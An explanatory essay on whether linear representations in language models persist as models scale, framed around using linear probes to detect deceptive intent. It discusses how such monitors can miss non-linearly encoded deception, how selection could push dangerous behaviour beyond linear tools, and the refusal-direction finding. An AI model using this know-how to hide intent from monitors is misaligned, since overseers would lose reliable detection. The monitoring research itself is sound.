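# Theoretical reasons to expect linear representations to persist or break down as AI models scale

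## What it means for a representation to be linear, and what persisting would mean

The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that neural networks store properties of their input as directions in their internal activity. Most current work on it concerns large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. A language model turns text into lists of numbers and processes them in a series of steps called layers. The list that a layer produces for a given input is called an activation. A list of d numbers can be treated as a point in d-dimensional space, or as an arrow from the origin to that point. In current models, d is usually in the thousands. A feature is a property of the input, or of the model's situation, that the activation may carry, such as that the text is French, the sentence is a question, or the user is a child. If the hypothesis is right, such a feature has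 a direction in the space, and the more strongly the feature is present, the further the activation extends along that direction.

Researchers look for features by training simple classifiers, called probes, on activations. A linear probe multiplies each entry of the activation by a weight, adds up the products, and adds a constant. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that, geometrically, the weighted sum is the dot product of the activation with a weight vector, and the constant shifts the flat boundary between "yes" and "no".

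The hypothesis matters for detecting deceptive intent because a deceptive model's own words are poor evidence, while a linear probe on its activations takes little enough compute to run on everything the model writes. If the model encodes the intent in a form that no weighted sum of activations can recover, a linear probe will miss it, no matter how many examples it is trained on.

### Storing a feature and reading it back

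Most later work starts from a definition in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), a study of very small networks by Elhage, Hume and colleagues at Harvard and the AI company Anthropic. They had safety in mind, and the commentary *Geometry of Distributed Representations* quotes their wish to be confident that models will never "deliberately deceive". In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) split the definition into two claims that researchers had often treated as one.

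Linear representation is a claim about how the activation is put together. Write f(x) for the activation on input x, and zᵢ(x) for the strength of feature i on that input. The features are linearly represented if there are fixed vectors a₁, …, aₘ such that

f(x) = z₁(x)a₁ + z₂(x)a₂ + … + zₘ(x)aₘ.

A representation is linear if the step from feature strengths to activation is linear. The features themselves can be non-linear functions of the input, and Elhage and colleagues consider it almost certain that the features networks represent are. For example, whether a sentence is sarcastic is a very non-linear function of its letters.

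Feature i is linearly accessible if a linear probe can recover its strength, zᵢ(x), from f(x). This means there is a probe vector bᵢ whose dot product with f(x) is within some small error ε of zᵢ(x) for every input x in a stated set.

It's easy to have linear representation without linear accessibility. Suppose the activation has a single entry and the model has to store three features, at most one of which is present at a time. If their directions are the numbers 1, 2 and 3, the activation is z₁ + 2z₂ + 3z₃, which fits the definition of linear representation exactly. A lookup table can recover every feature, since an entry of 2, for example, means that feature 2 is present. To read feature 2, a linear probe would have to return 1 when the entry is 2 and 0 when it is 1 or 3, but the probe can only multiply the entry by a fixed number, and no number gives those results. Adding a constant and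 a yes/no threshold doesn't help, because 2 lies between 1 and 3 and no single cut-off separates it from both.

Multiplying out the definition gives the general condition:

bᵢ · f(x) = zᵢ(x)(bᵢ · aᵢ) + the sum, over all other features j, of zⱼ(x)(bᵢ · aⱼ).

An accurate reading requires bᵢ · aᵢ to be close to 1 and the remaining terms, the interference, to add up to nearly zero. If at most k features are active at once, with strengths no greater than 1, and bᵢ · aᵢ is exactly 1, then the error stays below ε as long as every bᵢ · aⱼ with j ≠ i is smaller than ε/k in size. This leaves room for superposition, which means storing more features than there are dimensions, although Garg and colleagues prove that linear reading needs more dimensions than unrestricted reading does.

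The condition relates probe vectors to representation vectors, so the representation vectors of different features don't have to be at right angles to one another. Garg and colleagues illustrate this with the features "cat" and "happy". As a numerical example, let a_cat = (1, 0) and a_happy = (1, 1), which are 45 degrees apart. A text with cat-strength 2 and happy-strength 3 has the activation (5, 3). Its dot product with a_cat is 5 instead of the correct cat-strength, 2. The probe vector (1, −1) gives 5 − 3 = 2 because it is at right angles to a_happy. Likewise, the probe vector (0, 1) is at right angles to a_cat and gives the happy-strength, 3.

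Garg and colleagues construct extreme cases in which all the representation vectors point in almost the same direction, and so do all the probe vectors. Each feature's representation vector is nearly perpendicular to its probe vector, yet every reading is still accurate. The familiar picture, in which each feature has one direction and different features are at right angles, holds only when all the vectors have length close to 1 and the errors are small. So "the direction of a feature" is ambiguous in general, since it can mean either the representation vector that writes the feature or the probe vector that reads it.

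Yao, Li and Liu (2026) build a broader critique on this ambiguity in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*. In mathematics, a group is a set of transformations that one can combine and undo. Yao and colleagues ask which transformations of the activation space only change how it is described, and conclude that "linear representation" covers several related claims. A feature may be a constant displacement between paired inputs, a weighted sum that decodes a property, a term in an additive decomposition, or a whole subspace. These objects transform in different ways.

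If we double the first coordinate of a model's activations and adjust the later weights so that the outputs stay the same, a steering vector (1, 1), which researchers add to activations to change behaviour, becomes (2, 1). A probe vector (1, 1) has to become (½, 1) to keep giving the same readings. The two vectors were identical and are now 37 degrees apart, although the model still computes the same function. In a real model, some parts allow more changes of this kind than others. Yao and colleagues show that in standard attention (the part of the model that moves information between positions in the text), any invertible change of this kind to the internal "query" and "key" vectors can leave the outputs the same, so the angles between these vectors are not a property of the function that the model computes.

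Yao and colleagues' main example is the well-known finding that a single direction governs whether a chat model refuses a request. The original experiments used one estimated vector at its full length when adding it to activations, but used only its orientation when removing it. Yao and colleagues don't dispute that both interventions worked, but they argue that the combined conclusion, that there is one refusal direction, is stronger than either use establishes.

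### Linear does not mean one-dimensional

*Toy Models of Superposition* also combined two other ideas in its definition, and Chris Olah, one of the paper's authors, later called the definition confusing for that reason. In a 2024 note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, Olah separated the idea that features are one-dimensional from the idea that they behave linearly in the mathematical sense. He gave two criteria for linear behavior. Composition as addition means that when several features are present, the activation is the sum of their vectors. Intensity as scaling means that when a feature is more strongly present, its vector gets longer but keeps the same direction.

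A feature can meet both criteria and still take up several dimensions. The day of the week might be an example, since some models lay out the days around a circle. Each day would have its own direction from the origin, which could be used to detect that day, and a longer vector in that direction would mean the day is more strongly present.

Olah separates the two ideas because one matters much more than the other. Most interpretability methods would need little change if some features turned out to be multidimensional, but if features don't add and scale, even basic questions, such as how to interpret a model's weights, become unresolved again. He also considers a third criterion, that a linear function can recover a feature's intensity up to some noise, which is close to what Garg and colleagues call linear accessibility. He is unsure how to formalize this criterion or whether it belongs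 in the definition, so he leaves it out. It matters most to anyone who plans to use probes, and the one-entry example shows that addition and scaling alone don't guarantee it.

### Two features and their comparison

The standard example of something a linear probe cannot read is the exclusive-or, the property "A or B but not both". Let A be 1 if the model asserts a statement and 0 if it denies it. Let B be 1 if the model's own information supports the statement and 0 if it goes against it. The model is sincere when A and B are equal and insincere when they are unequal. (This is a toy version of lying, but the comparison at its core is realistic.)

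Suppose the activation stores only A and B, along two perpendicular directions. The four cases are then the corners of a square, with the two sincere cases at one pair of opposite corners and the two insincere cases at the other. No straight line separates the pairs. If a probe uA + vB + c were positive in exactly the insincere cases, then u + c and v + c would both be positive, and so would their sum, u + v + 2c. But c (the case A = B = 0) and u + v + c (the case A = B = 1) would both be zero or negative, so their sum, which is also u + v + 2c, would be zero or negative, a contradiction.

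Now let some earlier layer compute the product AB and store it along a third direction.

| A | B | AB | A + B − 2AB |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The last column is a weighted sum of the three stored numbers, with weights 1, 1 and −2, and it is 1 exactly when A and B differ. Making insincerity linearly accessible took one non-linear operation and one more direction. A probe can read a comparison like this only if the model has already done that work by the layer where the probe sits.

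Whether a representation looks linear also depends on which properties one counts as features. The best-known case is a small model trained on records of the board game Othello. Early work used non-linear probes to recover the state of the board from the model's activations, which looked like evidence against linearity. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that linear probes for "black stone" against "white stone" were only 62 to 75 per cent accurate, while probes for "my stone" against "your stone" reached 99 per cent at the fourth of seven layers. A stone's colour is the exclusive-or of whose stone it is and whose turn it is, so a model that stores ownership and turn along separate directions will look non-linear when probed for colour.

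This freedom to choose features is risky because, with enough of it, we can describe almost any code as linear. In the one-entry example, the code is perfectly linear and readable if we define the feature as "the number 1, 2 or 3".

### Distributed does not mean non-linear

Information spread over many neurons (the individual entries of the activation) can still be easy to read, though people often assume otherwise. *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) separates these two properties using coloured shapes, an example borrowed from neuroscience. Suppose there are four colours and four shapes. A local code gives each of the sixteen combinations its own neuron. A compositional code uses eight neurons, one per colour and one per shape, so a green square activates two of them. A dense code numbers the sixteen objects in binary and uses only four neurons.

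The compositional code is linear. Rotating the whole space makes every neuron respond to a mix of colours and shapes, but the code stays linear because a probe can take the rotation into account. Olah notes that a linear probe can't pick most colours and shapes out of the dense code, and that retrieving them takes a non-linear step. The one-entry code for three features sits in one neuron, so it isn't distributed, but linear probes still fail on it. A deceptive intent may therefore be easy for a linear probe to find even if it is spread across ten thousand neurons.

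Olah's local code also suggests that a successful linear probe doesn't prove the network has the feature being probed for. A linear probe for "red" works perfectly there by adding up the four neurons for red things, but Olah doesn't think such a network has a "red" feature. It has four separate features, and the probe may be the only thing that combines them.

### How much the hypothesis covers

In *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Smith (2024) distinguishes a weak form of the hypothesis, that some or many of the features a network uses are directions, from a strong form, that all or the vast majority are. He considers the weak form well supported but the strong form speculative, because however many linear features researchers find, many others could still be non-linear. If the strong form is false, he doubts that listing all of a model's features and checking each for danger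 makes sense as a safety strategy.

By late 2026 the literature has turned against the strong form. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call linearity a useful approximation in some settings but reject it as a universal law. The weak form survives, but Lee and colleagues argue that it is too easy to defend, because any counterexample can be dismissed as not one of the "some" features. The weak form is also close to useless for detecting deception, because it leaves open whether deceptive intent is one of those features.

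Lee and colleagues propose replacing the general hypothesis with specific ones. A claim of linearity should name the model, layer, feature and evaluation data, and say whether it concerns formation or use. A claim about formation is that some weighted sum of the activation's components, plus a constant, predicts the feature with average error on those data below a stated tolerance. A claim about use is that the model's later computation relies on the representation. If researchers alter the activation to change the feature, the output should change as it would if the feature had really been different.

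One reason to name the data comes from earlier work on word embeddings, the vectors that older language systems assigned to single words. These became famous for analogies such as "king is to man as queen is to woman". But Lee and colleagues note that GloVe, a widely used set of embeddings, scored 75 per cent on one analogy test and below 30 per cent on a larger one.

Their definition is weak for detecting deception because it averages error across inputs. If one input in ten thousand involves deceptive intent, a probe that always answers "no" is wrong only 0.01 per cent of the time and passes almost any tolerance. Garg and colleagues bound the error on every input in the set, which is much harder to satisfy and closer to what monitoring requires. Anyone using the averaged definition would at least have to weight the rare cases heavily or evaluate on data in which they are common.

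### What could persist

"Linear representations persist at scale" can mean that a direction for a given feature still exists in the larger model, that the same direction keeps working in new contexts, or that the model uses that direction. Scale can mean growth in width, depth, data, training compute or capability, and there is no reason to expect all of these to have the same effect.

Existence is the easiest to test, since researchers can train a new probe on each model, but the test can easily give a false positive. In a space of d dimensions, a linear probe with a constant term can separate up to d + 1 points in general position under any labelling, even a random one. A probe trained on 5,000 labelled statements in a model with 8,000-entry activations will therefore almost certainly find a "direction" that fits them all. Greater width makes such fits easier to find, so only performance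 on fresh examples counts as evidence.

It is harder to tell whether a direction will work in new contexts. *Compressed Computation* (2025), a study of a toy network that computes logical ANDs of its inputs, addresses a concern raised by the researcher Samuel Marks, who had observed that exclusive-or directions are commonly readable in models. If a probe for A is trained only on data where B is 0, it could learn either A or "A differs from B", because the two are identical on those data. Once B is 1, they give opposite answers. At least in the toy network, the probe will tend to learn A, because reading the exclusive-or takes much larger weights than reading A alone (up to about 13, against 4), and the usual training methods penalize large weights.

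In lie detection, the same tendency has the opposite effect. Suppose researchers train a probe for insincerity only on statements that the model's information contradicts, so that B is always 0. Insincerity then coincides with assertion, so the simplest probe detects assertion. It scores perfectly in training, but on statements that the model's information supports, it flags every honest assertion as a lie and misses every dishonest denial. The model does have a direction for insincerity, given by the weights 1, 1 and −2, but the probe has found a different one. Smith gives a less artificial reason for caution. In small language models, he found components that seemed to track whether a noun was singular or plural in one kind of sentence, but looked more specialized across the whole dataset. He concludes that a feature's meaning depends on how the network uses it, which need not be the same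 everywhere.

Whether the model uses a direction is a separate question, as the "red" probe shows. A direction might reliably track whether a text is about deception in every context, yet play no part in whether the model deceives. Only an intervention can show whether it does, and that requires a vector that writes the feature, which may not be the one a probe found.

None of these properties carries over automatically from one model to the next. Lee and colleagues note that physicists gather evidence about a universe that stays the same, whereas language models are replaced by new ones with new activation spaces. Yao and colleagues accept that the geometry of a particular set of trained weights is a fact about those weights, even if other weights would compute the same function. But they argue that this fact concerns only those weights, and that researchers would have to show that the geometry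 is stable across training runs before claiming anything more general. A forecast about models that nobody has trained yet is a much broader claim.

Such a forecast therefore needs a reason why training should produce linear representations. The reasons researchers gave around 2023 were informal. Useful abstractions might be inherently linear and compositional. Training might favour simple solutions, and linear ones are simple. Linear codes might compress and generalize better, which matters when a network has more to learn than it has room for. Strongly non-linear functions are hard to learn by gradient descent, the method of small corrections used to train these networks, and the usual non-linear operations inside the networks are nearly linear. Very wide networks might stay close to their random starting point, where a linear approximation describes them well.

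Many suggestive successes supported these reasons. Averaging the weights of separately trained variants of a model could produce a working model, and deleting a few directions could remove a concept. But the same discussions included a more worrying explanation, which was that people may find linear structure because it is the only kind they know how to detect. If developers then select models that look safe under linear tools, they could push dangerous behaviour into non-linear structure that those tools miss.

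## The argument from the additive residual stream

One reason to expect linear representations comes from the design of the transformer, the type of network behind almost all current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one activation for each. Each layer adds to this activation rather than replacing it, and researchers call the running total the residual stream.

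Let h₀ be the vector that the model looks up for a token at the start. Layer l takes the stream from the layer before it and performs two steps:

uₗ = hₗ₋₁ + Attention(N(hₗ₋₁))

hₗ = uₗ + MLP(N(uₗ))

N is normalization, which rescales the vector to a standard size. Attention brings in information from the streams of earlier tokens. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on one token at a time. It multiplies its input by a matrix W₁, applies a simple non-linear function to each resulting number (a neuron), and multiplies the result by a second matrix W₂. Substituting each equation into the next shows that the stream at any layer is h₀ plus the sum of all the attention and MLP outputs up to that point.

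Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as a communication channel. Each layer "reads" from it with a linear map and "writes" to it by adding a vector. By multiplying the matrix with which one layer writes by the matrix with which a much later layer reads, they obtain "virtual weights" that connect the two directly. The argument for linear features builds on this picture:

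1. Every layer adds its output to one shared vector, and the output stays there unless a later layer cancels it.
2. Every layer begins by multiplying that vector by a matrix, so it can take in any weighted sum of the entries at no extra cost.
3. Information that many later layers use is therefore cheapest to store as an added direction, with the length along it giving the strength.
4. Training favours cheap solutions, so features become linear.

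The extra computation is easiest to check on the one-entry code, in which the numbers 1, 2 and 3 stand for three different features. A later layer that uses feature 2 can compute ReLU(x − 1) − 2 ReLU(x − 2), where ReLU turns negative numbers into 0. The result is 1 when x is 2, and 0 when x is 0, 1 or 3. This takes two neurons, and the result is available only at the end of the MLP, so calculations that depend on it can't start until the next layer. If twenty layers each decode the feature this way, they use forty neurons in total. It takes fewer neurons for one layer to decode the feature and add the result to the stream along a separate direction for that feature. The other layers can then read it as part of a matrix multiplication they already perform.

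So the argument is strong for features that many components read and weak for features that only one component reads. Even for a widely used feature, it predicts linearity only from the decoding layer onwards.

Addition causes another problem for the one-entry code. If one layer writes 1 and another writes 2, the entry becomes 3, which stands for a different feature. If each feature has its own direction, both remain readable.

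In a July 2025 update from Anthropic, Olah restated the 2021 account in terms of features. An attention layer consists of several heads that work in parallel. If X is a feature of a token, let prev(X) be the feature "the previous token had X", and let say(X) be a feature that makes the model produce a token with X. One common kind of head turns X into prev(X), and another turns X into say(X). An induction head, which continues repeated patterns, combines them. If the current token is "Mrs" and "Mrs Dalloway" appeared earlier, the head attends to "Dalloway", because its prev feature matches "Mrs", and makes the model more likely to produce it. Olah expects the direction for prev(X) to often be a linear transformation of the direction for X.

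This works because a head is a linear map once its attention pattern is fixed, so it maps directions to directions. Heads often average over several tokens, which gives linear codes another advantage. Averaging a token with code 1 and a token with code 3 gives code 2, which represents the wrong feature, while averaging two separate directions gives both features at half strength. But Olah's restatement assumes that features are directions, so it shows how a transformer could use linear features without showing that training produces them.

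### Hewitt's objection

Elhage and colleagues wrote that the residual stream has "a deeply linear structure". In the note *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, John Hewitt of Columbia University asks what it is linear with respect to. The stream is linear in the layer outputs because it is their sum, but people who appeal to its linearity usually want adding a vector at one layer to have a predictable effect at later layers. Steering a model by adding vectors depends on that predictability.

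Suppose we add a vector v to the residual stream after layer q. The stream at a later layer then changes by v plus the changes in the outputs of the layers in between, which now receive different inputs. These output changes are non-linear in v because of the MLPs and normalization. Attention also mixes in information from other tokens.

For example, a stream might have a single entry, h = 0.5, and one later layer that adds ReLU(h − 1). If we don't change the stream, the layer adds 0 and the result is 0.5. If we first add 1, the stream becomes 1.5, the layer adds 0.5, and the result is 2, a change of 1.5. If we add 2 instead, the stream becomes 2.5, the layer adds 1.5, and the result is 4, a change of 3.5, so doubling the added vector more than doubles its effect.

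Hewitt then points out that a network without residual connections is a "sum" in the same sense. In such a network, each layer's output replaces the previous activation, so the current activation is a weighted sum of all the layer outputs so far, with a weight of 1 on the latest and 0 on the rest. If being a sum of layer outputs made the residual stream linear in some deep sense, the activations of every other neural network would be linear too.

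Hewitt also rejects the claim that layers read linearly, because starting with a matrix multiplication does not make a function more linear, and MLPs can approximate very complex functions. He objects to the claim that layers write linearly because normalization makes an MLP's contribution non-linear even in its own neurons. This is true of models that normalize the MLP's output. In the equations above, only the MLP's input is normalized, so the output is an exact weighted sum of fixed vectors, one per neuron. The weights are still non-linear functions of the stream.

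Since ReLU(−h) − ReLU(h) equals −h, an MLP with enough neurons can cancel the entire residual stream and write something else in its place. If we ignore normalization, a residual network can therefore reproduce the activations of an ordinary network of the same width, even one that uses thoroughly non-linear codes, so the architecture alone does not rule out such codes. Real models may do some of this cancelling, since Elhage and colleagues found neurons whose output weights point almost opposite to their input weights, which would delete information from the stream.

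However, the comparison with ordinary networks leaves out the weight on earlier outputs, which is 0 in an ordinary network and 1 in a residual network. The vector v therefore remains in the stream at later layers, along with whatever those layers add in response. A linear probe that reads v at layer q will keep working as long as the later changes are small along the probe vector, which depends on what the model has learned.

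The note is aimed at people who cite the architecture as a reason to trust particular methods, such as the logit lens, which applies the model's output layer to an intermediate activation to see which word scores highest. Hewitt thinks these methods should be judged by their results. He says the note isn't about the linear representation hypothesis. He accepts exact linearity only at the model's output, where the log-probabilities of words are linear in the final activation, apart from a term that all words share.

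### What residual connections make easier to learn

Hewitt does allow a weaker version of the argument. Residual connections very likely make it easier to learn functions that use the additive flow of information, and this may be why adding vectors works as often as it does.

Suppose each of three layers multiplies a small change in its input by 0.1. Without residual connections, the change shrinks to 0.1³, or a thousandth, of its original size. With them, each layer passes on the change plus a tenth of it, so the result is 1.1³, or about 1.33, times the original size, and most of that is the original change. Gradients are multiplied by the same factors as they pass backwards during training, so an early layer can learn from its effect on a much later one. *Muon as a Residual Connection* (2026) lists this among the standard explanations of why residual networks train well, along with the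 idea that their layers can easily keep their output close to their input.

*Minimal-Norm Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Classification* (2026) also gives an exact result for very small networks, with two layers and a single number as input. It adds a skip connection that passes an adjustable linear function of the input straight to the output. The skip connection doesn't change which functions are optimal, but it ensures that every solution meeting the standard conditions for an optimum is optimal, so training can't get stuck at a worse solution of that kind.

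This is the sort of result that Hewitt's concession needs, but it concerns the function a network computes and leaves open how the network stores features. The same is true of the explanations of why residual networks train well. Showing that additive solutions are easier to learn doesn't show that features are directions. It does support a default expectation that a feature computed early and used by many later layers will have a direction in most of the layers in between. It gives much less reason to expect this of a feature that one layer computes and only the next uses, and some other pressure in training could override the default.

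### Normalization and codes that use length

Every layer reads the stream through a normalization step, N, which affects what kinds of encoding a model can use. The most common version, RMSNorm, divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries and then multiplies each entry by a learned weight. Apart from the learned weights and a constant factor, this divides the vector by its length.

Suppose a model stores a positive number r in the length of the vector, as some small recurrent networks do. If the vector is (r, 0), normalization turns it into (1, 0) for every r. The next layer gets the same input whether r is 2 or 200, so it can't use the value. A linear probe on the raw stream could still read r from the first entry.

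Normalization preserves the value r if the vector also has a nonzero entry that does not scale with r. Normalizing (r, 1) gives (0.71, 0.71) when r is 1 and (0.95, 0.32) when r is 3, so r is still there as the ratio of the two entries. If the vector is (r, 0) with r positive, normalizing it always gives (1, 0), but a layer that receives this input can add the constant vector (0, 1) to the residual stream. The next layer then receives r as a ratio.

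Normalization can also make a non-linear code readable by a linear probe. Suppose a vector has two entries. The first is either r or −r, with the information carried only by its size, and the second is always 1. On the raw stream, no linear probe can separate r = 3 from r = 1. Any weighted sum of the entries has the same average over (3, 1) and (−3, 1) as over (1, 1) and (−1, 1), so it can't be above a cut-off for both vectors in one pair and below it for both in the other. After normalization, the second entry is 0.32 when r is 3 and 0.71 when r is 1, whatever the sign of the first entry, so a linear probe can separate the two cases using the second entry alone.

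In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) proved that a transformer can come to represent truth linearly in this way. They trained a one-layer transformer on sequences of two subject-attribute pairs, such as two countries, each followed by a capital. In each sequence, the attributes were either both correct or both random, so working out whether the first pair is true helps the model predict the last attribute.

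In the trained model, the subject and the attribute each contribute vectors that partly cancel if the attribute is correct. If we set all the model's coefficients to 1, the vectors cancel completely for a true pair, while a false pair leaves four entries of size 1, a vector of length 2. The other contents of the stream are therefore larger after normalization when the pair is true. Ravfogel and colleagues proved that, for weights of this form, a linear separator between true and false exists in the model's output at the first attribute with normalization but not without it. "True" here means only that the attribute is the usual one for that subject in the training data.

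Normalization makes the strengths of features harder to read exactly. Elhage and colleagues set it aside because, up to a scaling factor, it can be folded into the neighbouring weights. But that factor depends on everything in the stream. For example, dividing the vector (3, 4, 0) by its length, 5, turns the first entry into 0.6, while dividing (3, 4, 12) by its length, 13, turns the same entry into about 0.23.

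Large models contain entries like that 12. In *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026) found a few fixed entries that are very large on almost every token, and argue that these entries mainly serve to rescale the others through normalization. When they replaced normalization in a 2-billion-parameter model with a function that treats each entry separately, the largest activation fell from about 6,000 to 73, but training became less stable and prediction loss rose from 1.96 to 2.22.

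A positive scaling factor can't change the sign of a weighted sum, so a yes/no reading with its cut-off at zero gives the same answer before and after scaling. A reading with any other cut-off depends on what else is in the stream.

### More layers

Greater depth partly supports the argument, because more layers can read a feature written early, so a shared direction saves more computation. But it also gives a model more opportunities to decode a feature stored non-linearly. A model with 100 layers could leave a feature in a non-linear form for 60 of them, then decode it at layer 61 for the layers that need it. This would be consistent with the argument that a shared direction saves computation, but a linear probe at layer 50 would not find the feature.

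Depth also makes early information fainter. Suppose each layer adds a vector of length 1 at right angles to all the others. After 100 layers the stream has length 10, and normalization shrinks each contribution to 0.1. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) describes this effect, known as dilution. In this idealized case, a probe on the raw stream can still recover the original strength, but the model's own layers receive a weaker signal. Real outputs aren't all at right angles, so they also interfere with one another when read.

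The effect of an added vector also becomes less predictable with depth. Suppose a small change in a layer's input changes what that layer adds to the stream by at most 1 per cent as much. After 80 such layers, the combined response to a small added vector could be as large as 1.01⁸⁰ − 1, or 122 per cent, of the vector's own size.

### Designs that change the stream

Developers have begun to replace the plain sum, partly because of dilution. One family of designs, hyper-connections, keeps several parallel streams, usually four. If the rows of X are the streams, the update is

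X′ = BX + C F(AX).

Here A combines the streams into one input for the layer F, C distributes the layer's output among them, and B mixes the existing streams. The model computes all three partly from the current token. If B is unconstrained, repeated mixing can make signals grow uncontrollably. Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *mHC*, measured amplification of up to about 3,000 times in a 27-billion-parameter model. To prevent this, they require B's entries to be non-negative and each of its rows and columns to sum to 1. DeepSeek adopted this version for the models in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

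The constraint preserves part of the original argument. Because each column of B sums to 1, mixing never changes the total of the streams. If one stream holds a feature at strength z and another holds none of it, mixing might turn (z, 0) into (0.9z, 0.1z), which still sums to z. A probe that adds up the streams can therefore read the feature after any amount of mixing, even if the mixing differs from token to token. But mixing can erase differences between streams. If B averages two streams equally, (z, 0) and (0, z) both become (z/2, z/2), and no later layer can recover which stream the feature was in.

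In practice, mixing seems to be mild. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?*, studied DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters and 43 layers. Switching off mixing in the later half of the model raised perplexity (a measure of prediction error) by only 1.9 per cent, while doing the same in the earlier half raised it by 41 per cent. But replacing each early mixing matrix with its average over many tokens raised perplexity by just 0.2 per cent, so the early mixing is close to a fixed linear map. Such a map sends a direction to another direction, which should help linear features persist.

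A probe does have to be applied to the right stream. Zhao and colleagues found that the four streams start out identical but soon diverge, and that the stream a layer relies on most changes with depth. In the smaller models in Alimaskina, Molodtsov and Beznosikov (2026), *Analyzing Stream Collapse in Hyper-Connections*, by contrast, one stream came to hold most of the signal and most of the interpretable features. Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *Ablate and Rescue*, deleted pairs of streams from a 781-million-parameter model and then restored one of the two. On average, this undid between 58 and 84 per cent of the damage, depending on the streams. Deleting a feature's direction from one stream may therefore leave usable copies in others. These studies examine where information is held, but don't compare how linearly it is encoded in these models and in an ordinary transformer.

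*On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes a Gated Residual that also has four streams but never mixes them. Each stream is therefore a running sum of layer outputs, scaled by a factor that depends on the token. One stream specializes in carrying information from early layers to much later ones. In a 20-layer test model, the share of layer 15's attention input that came from the first layer's attention output rose from 2 per cent to 14 per cent. The claim that outputs persist is therefore more accurate for this design than for the ordinary transformer.

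The Gated Residual weakens the claim about linear reading, however. Before a layer reads the streams, each entry is multiplied by its own gate, a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the current contents of all four streams. Unlike normalization, which scales the whole vector by one factor, these gates can change its direction. Gates of 0.9 and 0.1 turn the direction (1, 1) into (0.9, 0.1), and on another token the gates might turn it the other way. A feature can therefore have a fixed direction in the stream while the layer that uses it receives a direction that varies from token to token.

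Attention Residuals depart further from the original design by making each layer's input a weighted average of earlier layers' outputs, with weights that depend on the token. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a model that uses a less resource-intensive version, which first sums the outputs within blocks of four transformer layers. Developers have a clear incentive to adopt such designs. In the Qwen team's comparison of 28-layer models, both the full version of Attention Residuals and the Gated Residual reduced the loss from 1.789 to 1.762.

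If layer 3 writes a feature along direction a with strength z, a later layer with weight w on layer 3 receives wza. The direction is unchanged, but w might be 0.5 on one token and 0.05 on the next. A more serious problem for the efficiency argument is that the layers no longer share a single vector that has to keep everything readable at once. Layers 3 and 7 could use the same direction for two different features, as long as no later layer gives much weight to both. A probe trained on the sum of all the outputs would confuse the two features, although the model would not.

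A monitor could record the routing weights to see which outputs each layer uses, but *When Does Routing Become Interpretable?* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that the weights reliably show this. In an ordinary transformer wrapped in a scheme that favoured recent layers, the weights merely reproduced the scheme. The paper found weights with distinct causal roles only in a model trained from scratch with this kind of routing.

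## Pressure from linear readout and gradient descent

Inside a transformer, an MLP can decode a non-linear code before using it. The model's output step can't, because it consists of dot products. A language model has an output vector g(y) for every token y in its vocabulary. To predict what follows a text x, it takes its last activation, f(x), and gives each token a score, or logit, equal to f(x) · g(y). The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

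P(y | x) = exp(f(x) · g(y)) / (the sum of exp(f(x) · g(y′)) over all tokens y′).

The total is the same for every token, so it cancels when we compare two of them:

ln [P(king | x) / P(queen | x)] = f(x) · (g(king) − g(queen)).

The left-hand side is the log-odds of "king" against "queen", and the right-hand side is a weighted sum of the entries of the last activation. In any model with this output step, the log-odds between two tokens are therefore linearly accessible at the last layer, with no error. Suppose "king" should be three times as likely as "queen" after one text and a third as likely after another. The earlier layers then have to produce activations for which this weighted sum is ln 3, or 1.10, after the first text and −1.10 after the second.

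Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, tested how much depends on the linear readout by training a two-layer transformer to do division modulo 97 with an MLP in place of the usual output vectors. The MLP got about 95 per cent of new problems right, while a linear probe on the same activations got about 20 per cent. From some random starting points, the network arranged the numbers around a circle, and the linear probe then succeeded too. So in this small network, training didn't reliably produce a linear code when the readout didn't need one.

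Saurez and colleagues also offer a theorem that any feature a linear map can recover in every context must lie in a subspace that doesn't change with context. But the theorem assumes linear recovery, which is most of what we want to explain. The proof splits each activation into a part that carries the feature and a remainder perpendicular to the reading vector w. We can move any vector perpendicular to w from one part to the other without breaking the proof's conditions, so the proof establishes a fixed vector for reading the feature but no particular vector for writing it.

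### From word pairs to concepts

A concept such as gender covers many word pairs, including "king" and "queen" or "man" and "woman", and each pair has its own difference vector. The softmax formula does not require these vectors to point the same way. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) gives two reasons why they might.

Their model of language consists of m yes/no concepts. Each combination of concept values has its own token, so the next token reveals the value of every concept. A context settles some concepts but not others. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" settles royalty but not gender. Only the settled concepts affect the next-token probabilities. Training can freely adjust the vector of every context and every token, because no network computes these vectors. A concept counts as linear if changing it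 alone moves the vector in the same direction, whatever the values of the other concepts.

The first reason concerns contexts that leave the concept open. Suppose that in all of these contexts, the model's log-odds between the two versions of every word pair equal the overall log-odds of the concept. Jiang and colleagues prove that the pairs' difference vectors are then parallel when projected onto the space those contexts span.

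For example, let male continuations be three times as likely as female ones in every context that leaves gender open. For every such context x,

f(x) · (g(king) − g(queen)) = ln 3 = 1.10 and f(x) · (g(man) − g(woman)) = ln 3 = 1.10.

Subtracting one equation from the other shows that the two difference vectors differ only by a vector orthogonal to every f(x), so their projections onto the space these contexts span are identical.

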